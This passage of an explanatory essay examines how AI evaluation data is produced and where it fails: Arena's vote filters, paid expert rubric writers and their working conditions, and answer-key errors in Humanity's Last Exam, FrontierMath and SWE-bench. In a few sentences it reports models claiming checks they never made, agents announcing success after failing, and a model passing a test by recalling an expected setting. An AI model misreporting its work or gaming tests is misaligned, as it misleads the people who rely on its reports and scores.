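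Access to this data was uneven. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of comparisons, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of this dispute is about definitions. Singh and colleagues reported 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

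Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. This makes sense because free use of good chatbots is all it offers voters. But the policy also gives the companies with the best models the most data for improving them.

### The site's rules in late 2026

The site now discards more votes than it used to. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* and its FAQ describe these filters:

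| Target | Rule |
|---|---|
| Votes after the names appear | The site ignores them |
| Very common prompts | The site keeps a limited number of votes on each, which removes about 10% of all votes |
| Attempts to find out which model is answering | The site removes these conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes |
| People with unusual voting patterns | Since September 2025, the site has removed votes that look arbitrary |

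Only the last filter directly targets careless voting. Arena doesn't report how many votes this filter removes, and it might miss someone who always prefers the more confident answer, because those votes might not look arbitrary.

The site also adjusts scores for style. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, started with answer length and the use of headings, bold text and lists. If voters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a model that always writes more gets a lead of about 70 points. The adjustment adds length to the Bradley–Terry formula as a separate influence on votes, estimates its effect from all the comparisons and removes it from the model's score. According to Arena, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models after the first adjustment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

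This is an improvement, but it can only correct for features that someone has thought to measure. It may also overcorrect, since some answers are longer because they contain more useful information. Arena has left the adjustment out of its search leaderboard by default since August 2025 because it found that style affects votes differently there.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from people who had opened an ordinary chat and unexpectedly received two answers to compare. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and it now corrects for this in the same way as for style. This is what one would expect if some people clicked without reading. The correction stops the bias from favouring particular models, but it can't recover what those people would have chosen if they had read both answers.

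Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several private versions of a model and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a fixed limit on private versions and publish every score. Arena instead marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. This addresses scores that were high by luck, but it doesn't stop developers from choosing models for their appeal to voters. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and gives less weight to comparisons between models that appear often, so that frequent exposure doesn't distort the scores.

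None of these rules tests whether the winning answer was correct. Arena has started to measure some failures separately. In October 2026 it introduced an Alignment Index that compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which they carried out tasks for users. Arena (2026) reports that even leading models sometimes claimed to have made checks that they had not. A voter who saw only the finished answer would probably have counted those claims in the model's favour.

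## Hired professionals and the companies that supply them

An AI developer that needs to know whether a medical or legal answer is correct, and not just whether users like it, can pay a doctor or lawyer to judge it. Developers often find these professionals through companies that recruit them as contractors and sell the data the contractors produce.

Demand for professionals grew because chatbots trained on ordinary preference labels sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful, according to Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers. Programming was the exception, because software can check automatically whether code runs. To get similar tests in other fields, AI companies now pay professionals to write rubrics, lists of criteria for grading an answer.

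Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, and its gross revenue reached roughly $2 billion a year by June 2026, according to the news site Bianet. Surge AI runs the platform DataAnnotation and supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Scale AI recruits through the platforms Outlier and Remotasks and claims to have more than 700,000 graduates. These companies and smaller rivals such as Micro1 and Handshake look for doctors, lawyers, bankers and programmers, as well as chefs, private investigators and people who can explain teenage humour. Many recruits have never worked with AI. Nieman Lab describes a journalism graduate Outlier found through her university's job portal.

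### From the expert's desk to the AI developer

Take a made-up example. A property lawyer joins a project without learning which company will use her work. She writes a request that a tenant might make: here is my lease, so what is the earliest date I can leave, and what will it cost? Some projects accept only requests that the AI gets wrong, which workers call stumpers, so she may have to try several leases before the model gives a wrong date. She then writes a rubric:

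| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Finds the clause that lets the tenant leave early | 3 |
| Gives 30 September as the earliest date | 4 |
| Warns that the tenant must pay a fee | 2 |
| Uses plain English | 1 |

An answer that is correct except for the date scores 6 out of 10. The lawyer or a colleague may also write an ideal answer, called a golden output, and a reasoning trace, which lists every step towards that answer as if the chatbot were thinking aloud.

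Other contractors review the rubric, and still others use it to grade chatbots' answers. The supplier then sends a batch of finished work to the developer and pauses the project while the developer checks how the data affects its model. Dzieza reports that the developer may then order more, ask for something slightly different or cancel.

Suppose the lawyer runs short of time and writes "states the earliest leaving date" instead of working out the date. A grader who doesn't study the lease will give full marks to right and wrong dates alike, so training won't teach the model the difference. If the lawyer works out the date carelessly and gets it wrong, the correct answer scores 6 and the mistaken one scores 10. In both cases the rubric looks complete, and a reviewer would have to read the lease to find the problem. A careless rubric affects every answer graded with it, rather than the single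 comparison affected by a careless preference label.

### What the work pays

The table compares the hourly pay that Mercor advertises to experts, as Dagens PS reports it, with figures from *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from platforms' public adverts. The last column gives the median rates at the lowest- and highest-paying platforms in the four weeks to 4 December 2026.

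| Field | Mercor's own adverts | Platform medians, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | $110–250 | $37–180 |
| Law | $60–150 | $20–141 |
| Finance | $60–180 | $18–180 |
| Software | No figure | $30–110 |

Pay varies between platforms partly because they hire in different countries. But even for jobs open to US residents, Surge advertised a median of $300 an hour in law, medicine and finance, while another platform, Volga Partners, advertised $24. Top rates reach $1,000 an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

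Mercor says its experts earn $111 an hour on average, compared with $31 for the average AI trainer. Both figures come from the company, which took the second from job sites such as Glassdoor. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* suggests that general labelling pays even less. The Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for that study and interviewed 15 in depth. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. The sample is small, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer a union's survey.

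Hourly rates also leave out unpaid time. Two-thirds of the workers surveyed spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid earns $11.76 an hour overall.

Professionals also have to wait for work. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, says Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $930 a week each, or about eight hours' work at the average rate of $111 an hour, so either most of them work short hours or many earn far less than the average rate. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand for experts is three to four times what the company can supply, yet Dzieza met contractors who had waited weeks or months for a project. Both can be true because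 demand moves between fields. A linguist who lost his project after a year found adverts only for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

### How working conditions affect care

Applicants usually begin with an unpaid video interview with an AI. Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants, according to Bianet. The low rate may mostly reflect a huge number of applicants, because automated interviews cost the company little and it pays several hundred dollars for referrals. Screening raises quality if it measures skill in the job. These interviews also assess how people speak, which may favour fluent candidates over careful ones. Unpaid tests may put off the best-qualified people, because their time is worth the most.

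Time limits often shrink once a project is under way. One retail expert had to write requests that an AI could not handle, and her time target fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to stump them, then used another chatbot to make the result sound more human. In the union's survey, more than half of the workers whose tasks had an estimated time felt it was often too short for accurate work.

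Some suppliers also withhold pay for tasks that run over the time limit. Experts are then fully paid for careless work but have to put in unpaid hours to work carefully. Chris, a television producer who works for Mercor, switched off the company's tracking software while he read instructions and whenever he exceeded the limit, and kept working without pay. This protected the quality of his work, but the records showed him finishing on time, so his managers had less reason to allow more time.

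The software, Insightful, tracks work to the second and can lead to deductions for time it classes as unproductive. Mercor requires such software to keep people from cutting corners, and a spokeswoman said it had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* (Tangermann, 2026). Monitoring should improve quality where it catches cheating, but the retail expert avoided it by switching the software off. Managers can also see how long every task took, but can find an error, such as a wrong date in a rubric, only by having someone redo the work, so workers who fear dismissal will worry about speed before accuracy.

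Suppliers can close an account without explaining why. Dagens PS cites a worker who lost an account and $3,000 in unpaid earnings after being accused of cheating, which the worker denied. Scale's own files listed some contractors as "mistakenly banned", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Mistaken bans are hard to avoid. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers cheat, and a check catches 80% of the cheats but also flags 5% of honest workers. If the supplier bans everyone flagged, it bans 80 cheats and 45 honest workers. The threat of a ban discourages cheating, but less so if honest workers expect to lose their accounts anyway. Workers who did make a mistake also can't learn from it if the supplier doesn't explain the ban.

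Projects end just as abruptly. Ettinger's *AI firm fires 1,000 contractors* reports that Scale cut off more than 1,000 contractors in one day, citing a change of business strategy. Vermes's *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* reports that Mercor dropped a philosophy graduate with a PhD two weeks into a $55-an-hour contract. The quality of the work suffers when a supplier drops people who have just learned the job. Confidentiality rules make this worse because experts can't tell their next employer what they did, so careful work does little for their reputation.

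In November 2025, Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 workers tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, and invited them to do the same job for $16. It also removed the channels where they could ask for help. Workers who can't ask about unclear instructions will make more mistakes, however hard they try.

California's rules on platform workers, among the strictest in the United States, could entitle such contractors to employee protections like the state's minimum wage of more than $16 an hour. Workers have sued Mercor and Surge for classifying them as contractors, and Scale agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle similar claims. For now, contractors have little power to resist shorter deadlines because they can't legally form a union, as Nolan points out in *An Existential Threat to Organized Labor's Ability to Help People*.

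In the union's survey, 52% also believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. This could make them resentful and careless, although the workers in Dzieza's feature mostly carried on because they needed the money. Improvements in the models affect the work more directly, by making the tasks harder. The linguist used to submit three or four rubrics a week but was later lucky to manage one, because the AI could answer almost everything he asked. If deadlines don't allow for this, experts have less time to check each rubric.

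### The supplier's own incentives

Suppliers shorten deadlines because of pressure from their customers as well as to please impatient managers. Half a dozen AI companies award most of the large contracts, some worth tens of millions of dollars, and they often change their minds about what they want. According to Dzieza, when new instructions make each task longer, the supplier has already given the developer a cost estimate, so it cuts pay or tells people to work faster.

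Mercor's figures allow a rough estimate of what it may have gained from the pay cut. Paying contractors $4 million a day comes to $1.46 billion a year, which would leave at most 27% of $2 billion in revenue for Mercor's other costs and profit. At that margin, Mercor would charge about $28.80 for an hour of work that pays $21. If the price stayed the same when pay fell to $16, Mercor would keep $12.80 an hour instead of $7.80, an increase of 64%. Meta may have negotiated a lower price, in which case Mercor gained less.

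The supplier can also save money by reviewing less. It may lose the contract if the developer discovers a bad batch, but it loses nothing from errors that go undiscovered. It therefore has the most reason to remove faults that the developer will notice, such as gibberish or obvious AI text. The supplier and the developer may both miss a wrong leaving date in a tidy rubric.

A developer can judge a supplier more easily than it can judge one labeller, because it can see how a whole batch affects a model. But that effect also depends on the other training data and on how hard the requests are. If the developer measures improvement with rubrics from the same supplier, it may also miss errors that the training and test rubrics share.

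### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

In 2025, the magazine Inc. reported on internal Scale documents about Bulba Experts, a programme that called for specialists to help train Google's AI (summarised in Landymore, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*). For 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded the programme with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT.

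Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid. Some came back after Scale removed them by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. A former manager whose job included approving contractors' work said that nobody checked whether people had the required degrees and that there weren't enough staff to track down the spammers. Scale's allocations team once sent 800 spammers to the manager's team.

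If these accounts are accurate, workers had almost no incentive to be careful. People without the expertise could gain little accuracy by trying harder, those who submitted rubbish were unlikely to be caught, and a ban was a weak deterrent if they could return.

Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos, the company told staff to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, which punished honest workers there and did little to stop anyone with a VPN. It also advised supervisors to use ZeroGPT, an AI-text detector. General-purpose detectors like it had done poorly on Veselovsky and colleagues' medical summaries.

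Scale disputed the report. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, said it contained many inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025)). This is compatible with much of the evidence, since a company that writes memos about removing spam is at least trying to remove it, and Scale could have paid spammers and then discarded their work. Inc. only raised the question of whether bad data had reached Google. The documents are therefore good evidence that Scale had a serious spam problem, but not that Google trained on the spam. They also describe a programme from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of the quality of Outlier's work in 2026.

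### Whether high pay buys care

Foody argues that success in this market depends on finding excellent people and treating them very well. Some evidence supports this. Workers who joined Mercor early told Dzieza that it paid better than its rivals and gave them human supervisors who answered questions. Selective hiring can also bring in skills that bonuses can't create. AI companies also keep buying from Mercor, whose annualised revenue rose from $760 million to about $2 billion in four months, which suggests that its data has some value.

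High hourly pay can also encourage effort if careless workers stand to lose it, as Ho and colleagues' proofreaders did. Suppose an expert works 20 hours a week at $100 an hour and could earn $60 an hour elsewhere, so losing the project would cost her $800 a week. Checking a rubric properly takes an extra hour and a half, which is unpaid because she has reached the time limit, so she gives up $90 she could have earned elsewhere. Suppose also that skipping the check raises her chance of a serious error from 10% to 50%, and that the supplier redoes one rubric in 20 and drops anyone it catches making such an error.

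If the project has ten weeks left, she would lose $8,000 by being dropped, and the check is worth

0.05 × 0.40 × $8,000 = $160

to her, so she does it. If she earned only $70 an hour, the check would be worth $40 and she would skip it. High pay therefore does buy care in this example, but only while she expects the project to last. With two weeks left, the check is worth $32 even at $100 an hour. She needs to expect nearly six more weeks of work before it is worth her while, and many of these projects end sooner or without warning.

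Repeat business should discipline suppliers in the same way, but the clearest case of a supplier losing customers apparently had another cause. OpenAI began cutting its remaining ties with Scale days after Meta invested billions of dollars in the company and hired its founder, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). Google left after the same deal. AI companies have an obvious reason not to share their plans with a supplier that a competitor partly owns, though quality may also have played some part, since OpenAI had already been reducing its use of Scale.

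The press reports and the union's survey describe pay and conditions but don't measure how many rubrics are wrong, so they can't show whether high pay outweighs the short deadlines and sudden cancellations. Independent experts could test this directly by redoing a random sample of rubrics from before and after a cut in pay or time, without knowing which were which. Mercor's pay cut on the Meta project would have suited a similar test because the same people did the same job for 24% less, although the loss of the help channels would have made the result harder to interpret.

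Such a test is affordable. A developer would need about 680 rubrics from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share that are faulty from 10% to 15%. If each takes three hours to redo at $110 an hour, the test would cost about $450,000, or less than 5% of a $10 million contract. Getting the experts to agree on which rubrics are faulty would be harder, so the developer would do best to start with questions that have a definite answer, such as the date in the lease.

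## Test questions written to defeat AI models

To test AI models, researchers also collect questions that the models get wrong. They need a steady supply, because a test stops being useful once the best models answer nearly every question correctly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 models scored over 90% on MMLU, once a hard test of academic knowledge.

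Whoever writes a question also supplies the answer key. The harder the question, the fewer people can tell whether the key is right, and checking it may take as long as solving the problem.

### How three tests paid for their answer keys

Rein, Hou and colleagues tied pay to correct answer keys when they built GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The question writers had PhDs or were working towards them. Other experts in the same field then answered the questions, as did skilled people from other fields, who could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Writers earned bonuses when the experts' answers matched the key and when the outsiders' answers didn't, and the experts earned bonuses for correct answers. The outsiders got 34% right, while the experts got 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised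 afterwards.

A bonus only for defeating outsiders would have rewarded wrong answer keys, because people match a wrong key only by luck or by making the same mistake. The bonus for matching experts discourages wrong keys. Suppose a writer gets $20 for each of two experts who match the key, and experts match 70% of sound keys but 10% of wrong ones. A wrong key then earns the writer an average of $4 from this bonus, $24 less than a sound one.

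For Humanity's Last Exam, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them academics or people with graduate degrees. The public exam has 2,500 questions.

Before submitting a question, writers had to try it on several leading models. Every model had to fail a question that needed an exact answer, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, in case it had guessed. Questions that passed went to reviewers with graduate degrees, who spent an estimated three to five minutes on each. They didn't have to check the answer if that would take more than five minutes. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, which few biologists could confirm in that time.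 In a second round, the organisers and the most thorough reviewers chose the final questions, with access to the first reviewers' comments.

An advert from OpenTrain AI offers $74–127 for each accepted question and $16–27 for each review. The advertised project uses the exam's name, but its connection with the original organisers is unclear. Mercor says its experts average $111 an hour, and at that rate $16–27 pays for about nine to fifteen minutes of a reviewer's time.

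FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of them. OpenAI can see the solutions to all but 50, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement.

An advert that appears to be for this project offered full-time writers $2,000 a month plus a bonus, starting at $300 a question, that depended on how many questions they delivered and how difficult these were (Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*). Epoch planned to judge difficulty by criteria that writers saw in advance. This is safer than judging it by whether models fail, but a bonus for difficulty still doesn't reward writers for getting the answer key right.

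Epoch AI also advertised for a project lead to recruit the writers and review their work. At the time, it planned to produce about 1,000 questions in around seven months, which would have given a full-time lead little more than an hour per question. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Other mathematicians helped vet the problems, but Epoch doesn't say in its public descriptions how long they spent or what they earned.

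For the hardest problems, called Tier 4, Epoch AI invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day meeting. It paid their travel costs and expected each to bring a problem from their own research and discuss it with the colleagues closest to their field. Those colleagues were probably the best available checkers, but two days is a short time to check problems that can take days to solve.

### Why wrong keys survive when models must fail

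A question with a wrong answer key looks like one that the models can't solve. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys. The models solve 90% of the 950 sound questions and fail the other 95. They also appear to fail all 50 questions with wrong keys, because a correct answer doesn't match the key. The organisers keep the 145 questions that the models appear to fail, and 50 of these (34%) have wrong keys.

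In general, if a share e of submitted keys is wrong and models solve a share s of the sound questions,

share of kept questions with wrong keys = e / (e + (1 − e) × (1 − s))

The table shows what happens when 5% of submitted keys are wrong.

| Sound questions that models solve | Questions kept, out of 1,000 | Wrong keys among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5% |
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 80% | 240 | 21% |
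| 90% | 145 | 34% |
| 95% | 98 | 51% |
| 99% | 60 | 84% |

Writers make the same number of mistakes in every row, but better models remove more of the good questions. A method that worked tolerably in 2023 can therefore produce a mostly faulty test a few years later. Models will sometimes match a wrong answer key, especially in multiple choice. The formula assumes they never do, so the actual shares of faulty questions are a little lower.

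Humanity's Last Exam logged over 70,000 attempts to defeat the models, about 13,000 of which led to questions that went to human review. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those defeated the models, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%. This estimate is rough, because many attempts were probably new versions of the same question. Rewording adds to the problem, because a writer who keeps changing a question until the models fail may stop at a version that has become ambiguous.

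Reviewers can remove questions with wrong keys, but they have to find nearly all of them. In the example with 145 questions, they would need to catch 45 of the 50 wrong keys, and reject no sound questions, to bring the share of wrong keys back to 5%. If they catch only one in five because they have just a few minutes, 30% of the remaining questions still have wrong keys.

Keeping the questions that experts answer correctly has the opposite effect. If both experts from the GPQA example must match the key, about 466 sound questions and an average of 0.5 faulty ones remain from the same 1,000 submissions. GPQA Diamond, a popular subset of 198 questions, was filtered in roughly this way. The organisers lose half of their sound questions, probably including some of the hardest, and an expert who shares the writer's misconception will still approve a wrong key.

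### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific papers, found some of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam puzzling. It used independent experts and its agent Crow to check the answers to 321 chemistry and biology questions against published research. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that about 30% of the answers directly contradicted the research, about 50% had support and about 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

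FutureHouse had a commercial reason to look for errors in the answer key. An agent that finds the published answer loses marks whenever the key contradicts it, and a successful audit shows what the agent can do. That motive doesn't make the finding wrong, but an answer that contradicts a published paper isn't necessarily an error, since papers can be wrong or out of date.

The organisers replied by having several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and letting the question writers answer objections. They reported disagreement with the answer key on about 18% of the questions. When they counted a question as disputed if a single expert objected, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. Phan and colleagues argue that lone reviewers miss things. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the matter and the others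 had overlooked. Phan and colleagues add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option.

These are reasonable objections to the 30% figure. But nobody else can check the answer to a question that rests on one person's unpublished experience, and the writers who defended their questions had a co-authorship and perhaps a prize at stake. The 18% figure may therefore be too low, just as FutureHouse's may be too high. Even 18% is a lot for a test whose questions are supposed to have unambiguous, easily verifiable answers.

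Before release, the organisers had experts audit 300 questions, removed or revised others with similar faults, and audited another 300. They estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public set. The sample of 300 gives a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points. If the key is wrong in all those cases, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%.

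After release, the organisers paid for reports of serious errors through a bug bounty and recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of questions in full. The paper credits these students by name as auditors. The organisers also removed questions that a model could easily answer with a web search and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting. People therefore solved only a sample of the questions in full, mostly after researchers had begun to use the scores.

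### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

In May 2026, Epoch announced that a review with AI help had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). People then went through the problems, and Epoch published a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes:

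| Part of the test | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch could repair most of the faulty problems, so the mathematicians' questions were usually worth asking. The 42% includes every problem with an error that the update addressed, and some of these may have had correct final answers. But if a third of the problems had fatal errors, a perfect mathematician could have scored only about 67% on the old version.

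Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. This makes sense if most of the wrong answer keys lowered every strong model's score by the same amount. The old scores were therefore still reasonably good for comparing models, but they badly understated how much mathematics AI could do.

The audit also weakens the idea that commissioned specialists will produce accurate answer keys. The question writers were experts, many were paid by the question, and other mathematicians vetted their work. Errors probably remained because there wasn't enough time for a second person to solve each problem independently. Paying for that time would have cost about $175,000, assuming 350 problems at five hours each and $100 an hour.

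### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Each problem comes from a public project, and the corrected program must pass a set of automatic tests. Programmers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, not other people's. In 2024, OpenAI had expert software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier version, with three assigned to each, and kept 500.

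By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit to find out whether the models or the tests were the cause. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on each problem and selected 138 problems that the model did not consistently solve. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team re-examined any fault they reported.

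The engineers found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the task didn't mention. One test depended on a function being called get_annotation, so it rejected working solutions that used any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work that the task didn't ask for. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also checked fixes for two others. Another 5.1% of the problems had various other faults.

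The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were those its model often failed. This is the selection effect from the table, though here it helped the auditors find faults. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. If the faulty problems were also impossible, an honest model could score at most 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that.

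GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the task never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. Faulty answer keys can therefore reward a model that saw the expected answer during training over one that solves the stated problem.

Because the audit examines problems that a model failed, it can find tests that are too strict but rarely ones that are too lenient. To find tests that accept broken code, engineers would also have to inspect a sample of the solutions that passed.

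OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and found serious faults in about 30% of 731 tasks, according to NeuronFeed.

### Why the audits came after publication

Organisers get most of their rewards when they publish a test. Checking it thoroughly beforehand takes their money and time, but most of the benefit goes to people who use the scores later. Having two specialists each spend an hour on every public question in Humanity's Last Exam, at $100 an hour, would have cost $500,000, as much as the whole prize pool. Extra checking would also have delayed a test that was likely to become too easy for models quickly.

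The later auditors had more to gain. FutureHouse and OpenAI had systems that lost marks because of wrong answer keys. Epoch runs its own leaderboard, and its reputation suffers if strong models expose mistakes it hasn't corrected. Epoch also works for OpenAI, which benefits from higher scores, although the stable ranking doesn't suggest that the corrections favoured one company.

Audits also became easier as models improved. When GPT-4o scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, its disagreement with a key was almost no evidence that the key was wrong. If 5% of keys are wrong and a model solves 3% of sound questions, only 5.1% of its apparent mistakes come from wrong keys, so an auditor would do about as well picking questions at random. If the model solves 90%, the same formula used for the filtered tests gives 34%, so an expert who re-examines its apparent mistakes will find a wrong key in about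 one of every three.

Organisers can therefore improve an existing test at little expense by running each new generation of models on it, sending the answers marked wrong to experts and publishing corrections. They should also send some answers marked right. Otherwise they will correct only the errors in the answer key that lower scores, which will make models look slightly better than they are.

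Prize organisers could also help by withholding part of each payment until two experts had independently reached the writer's answer, as the GPQA bonuses partly did, or by paying it a year later if nobody had found a mistake. Delayed pay would give writers a reason to check their work, but it might put off busy academics, and a mistake that only a few specialists could spot might go unnoticed for the year anyway.

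### Three independent labels for every item

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took a slower approach with a smaller set to test AI judges. These judges decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, such as editing a file or finding something on a website. Each item is a recording of the agent's actions, reasoning and screenshots, up to 100 steps long, labeled by whether the agent succeeded.

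Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions, and other annotators removed those that were ambiguous or impossible, which left about 800. Agents built on four families of models then attempted these, with a mixture of successes and failures. Sun and colleagues didn't require an AI judge to get an item wrong before including it.

Three people labelled each recording independently. They had to read it in full and identify what kind of error, such as bad planning or a misread screen, caused each failure. A unanimous verdict stood. Otherwise, two senior reviewers examined the recording together and decided, instead of taking the majority answer. They discarded recordings with remaining faults rather than force a label.

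If three people are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, they all agree on 73% of items and are almost never all wrong, so the senior reviewers can spend their time on the other 27%. But agents often announce success when they have failed, and three hurried labellers could all believe the announcement. They are less likely to do so if they have to read every step. The AI judges in the study often made this mistake, accepting failed attempts far more often than they rejected successful ones.

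The labelling and later checks took about 800 hours and produced 1,019 labelled recordings, or about 47 minutes of work per recording. At the same rate, the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam would have needed about 1,960 hours. At $111 an hour, that would cost roughly $217,000, less than half of the prize pool. This estimate is probably too low, because three people can follow a recording of someone using a spreadsheet more easily than three specialists can agree on a question about hummingbird anatomy.

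Labels made by a careful procedure can still be wrong. Sun and colleagues put 284 of the recordings, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on, into a harder subset and checked them again. The best AI judge scored below 70% on this subset. Some of its apparent mistakes could be errors in the labels, so these 284 recordings would be the best place for an outside audit to start.

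## Paying people to check an AI that is almost always right

Many labellers now start with a label proposed by an AI model, such as a box around a pedestrian or a category for a document, and confirm or correct it. Labelling software such as Labelbox and Label Studio supports this, and people work this way on images, video and text, according to Yin and colleagues. It saves time, because confirming a correct box takes one click. But a worker can also click without looking, and the better the AI is, the less likely anyone is to notice.

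The pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A company may therefore give up on having people check the AI even when checking would produce the best results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper.

### Why the bonus grows as errors become rarer

Let p be the AI's error rate and q the share of its errors that a careful checker catches. Someone who accepts every suggestion is right on 1 − p of the items, and someone who checks is right on 1 − p + pq. Checking adds only pq to accuracy, so the spot-check condition from the first section becomes

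B ≥ c / (r × p × q)

In the opening example, a careful look costs 10 cents and the buyer re-examines 5% of items. If the AI is wrong on 1% of items and a careful checker catches 90% of its errors, the bonus for each re-examined item that is right must be at least 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.01 × 0.9), or about $222, compared with $4.44 without the AI.

| AI's error rate | Bonus per checked item | Average pay per item for a careful checker | Average pay per item for someone who accepts everything |
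|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $22 | $1.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $222 | $11.10 | $11.00 |
| 0.1% | $2,222 | $111.10 | $111.00 |

The last two columns always differ by 10 cents, the worker's cost of checking. She would earn the rest without checking. As before, re-examining more items would reduce the bonus but not the average pay.

In economics, a rent is pay beyond what compensates a worker for her effort. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes the same effect in investment projects. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the employer has to pay a larger rent to make her work.

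### Delay the AI, trust it or choose a weaker one

Knowledge at Wharton lists three things a rational manager might do instead: limit or delay the use of AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

A made-up case shows how each option can make sense. Every wrong label costs the company $500. It can buy an AI that is wrong on 1% of items or a weaker one that is wrong on 5%, and careful checkers catch 90% of the errors from either. A person who labels from scratch spends $1 of her time and gets 99.5% of items right, while a guesser gets 50%. The company spot-checks 5% of human work and pays the smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile.

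| Arrangement | Pay per item | Cost of remaining errors per item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI and a checker, if the company could see effort | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.60 |
| No AI | $2.01 | $2.50 | $4.51 |
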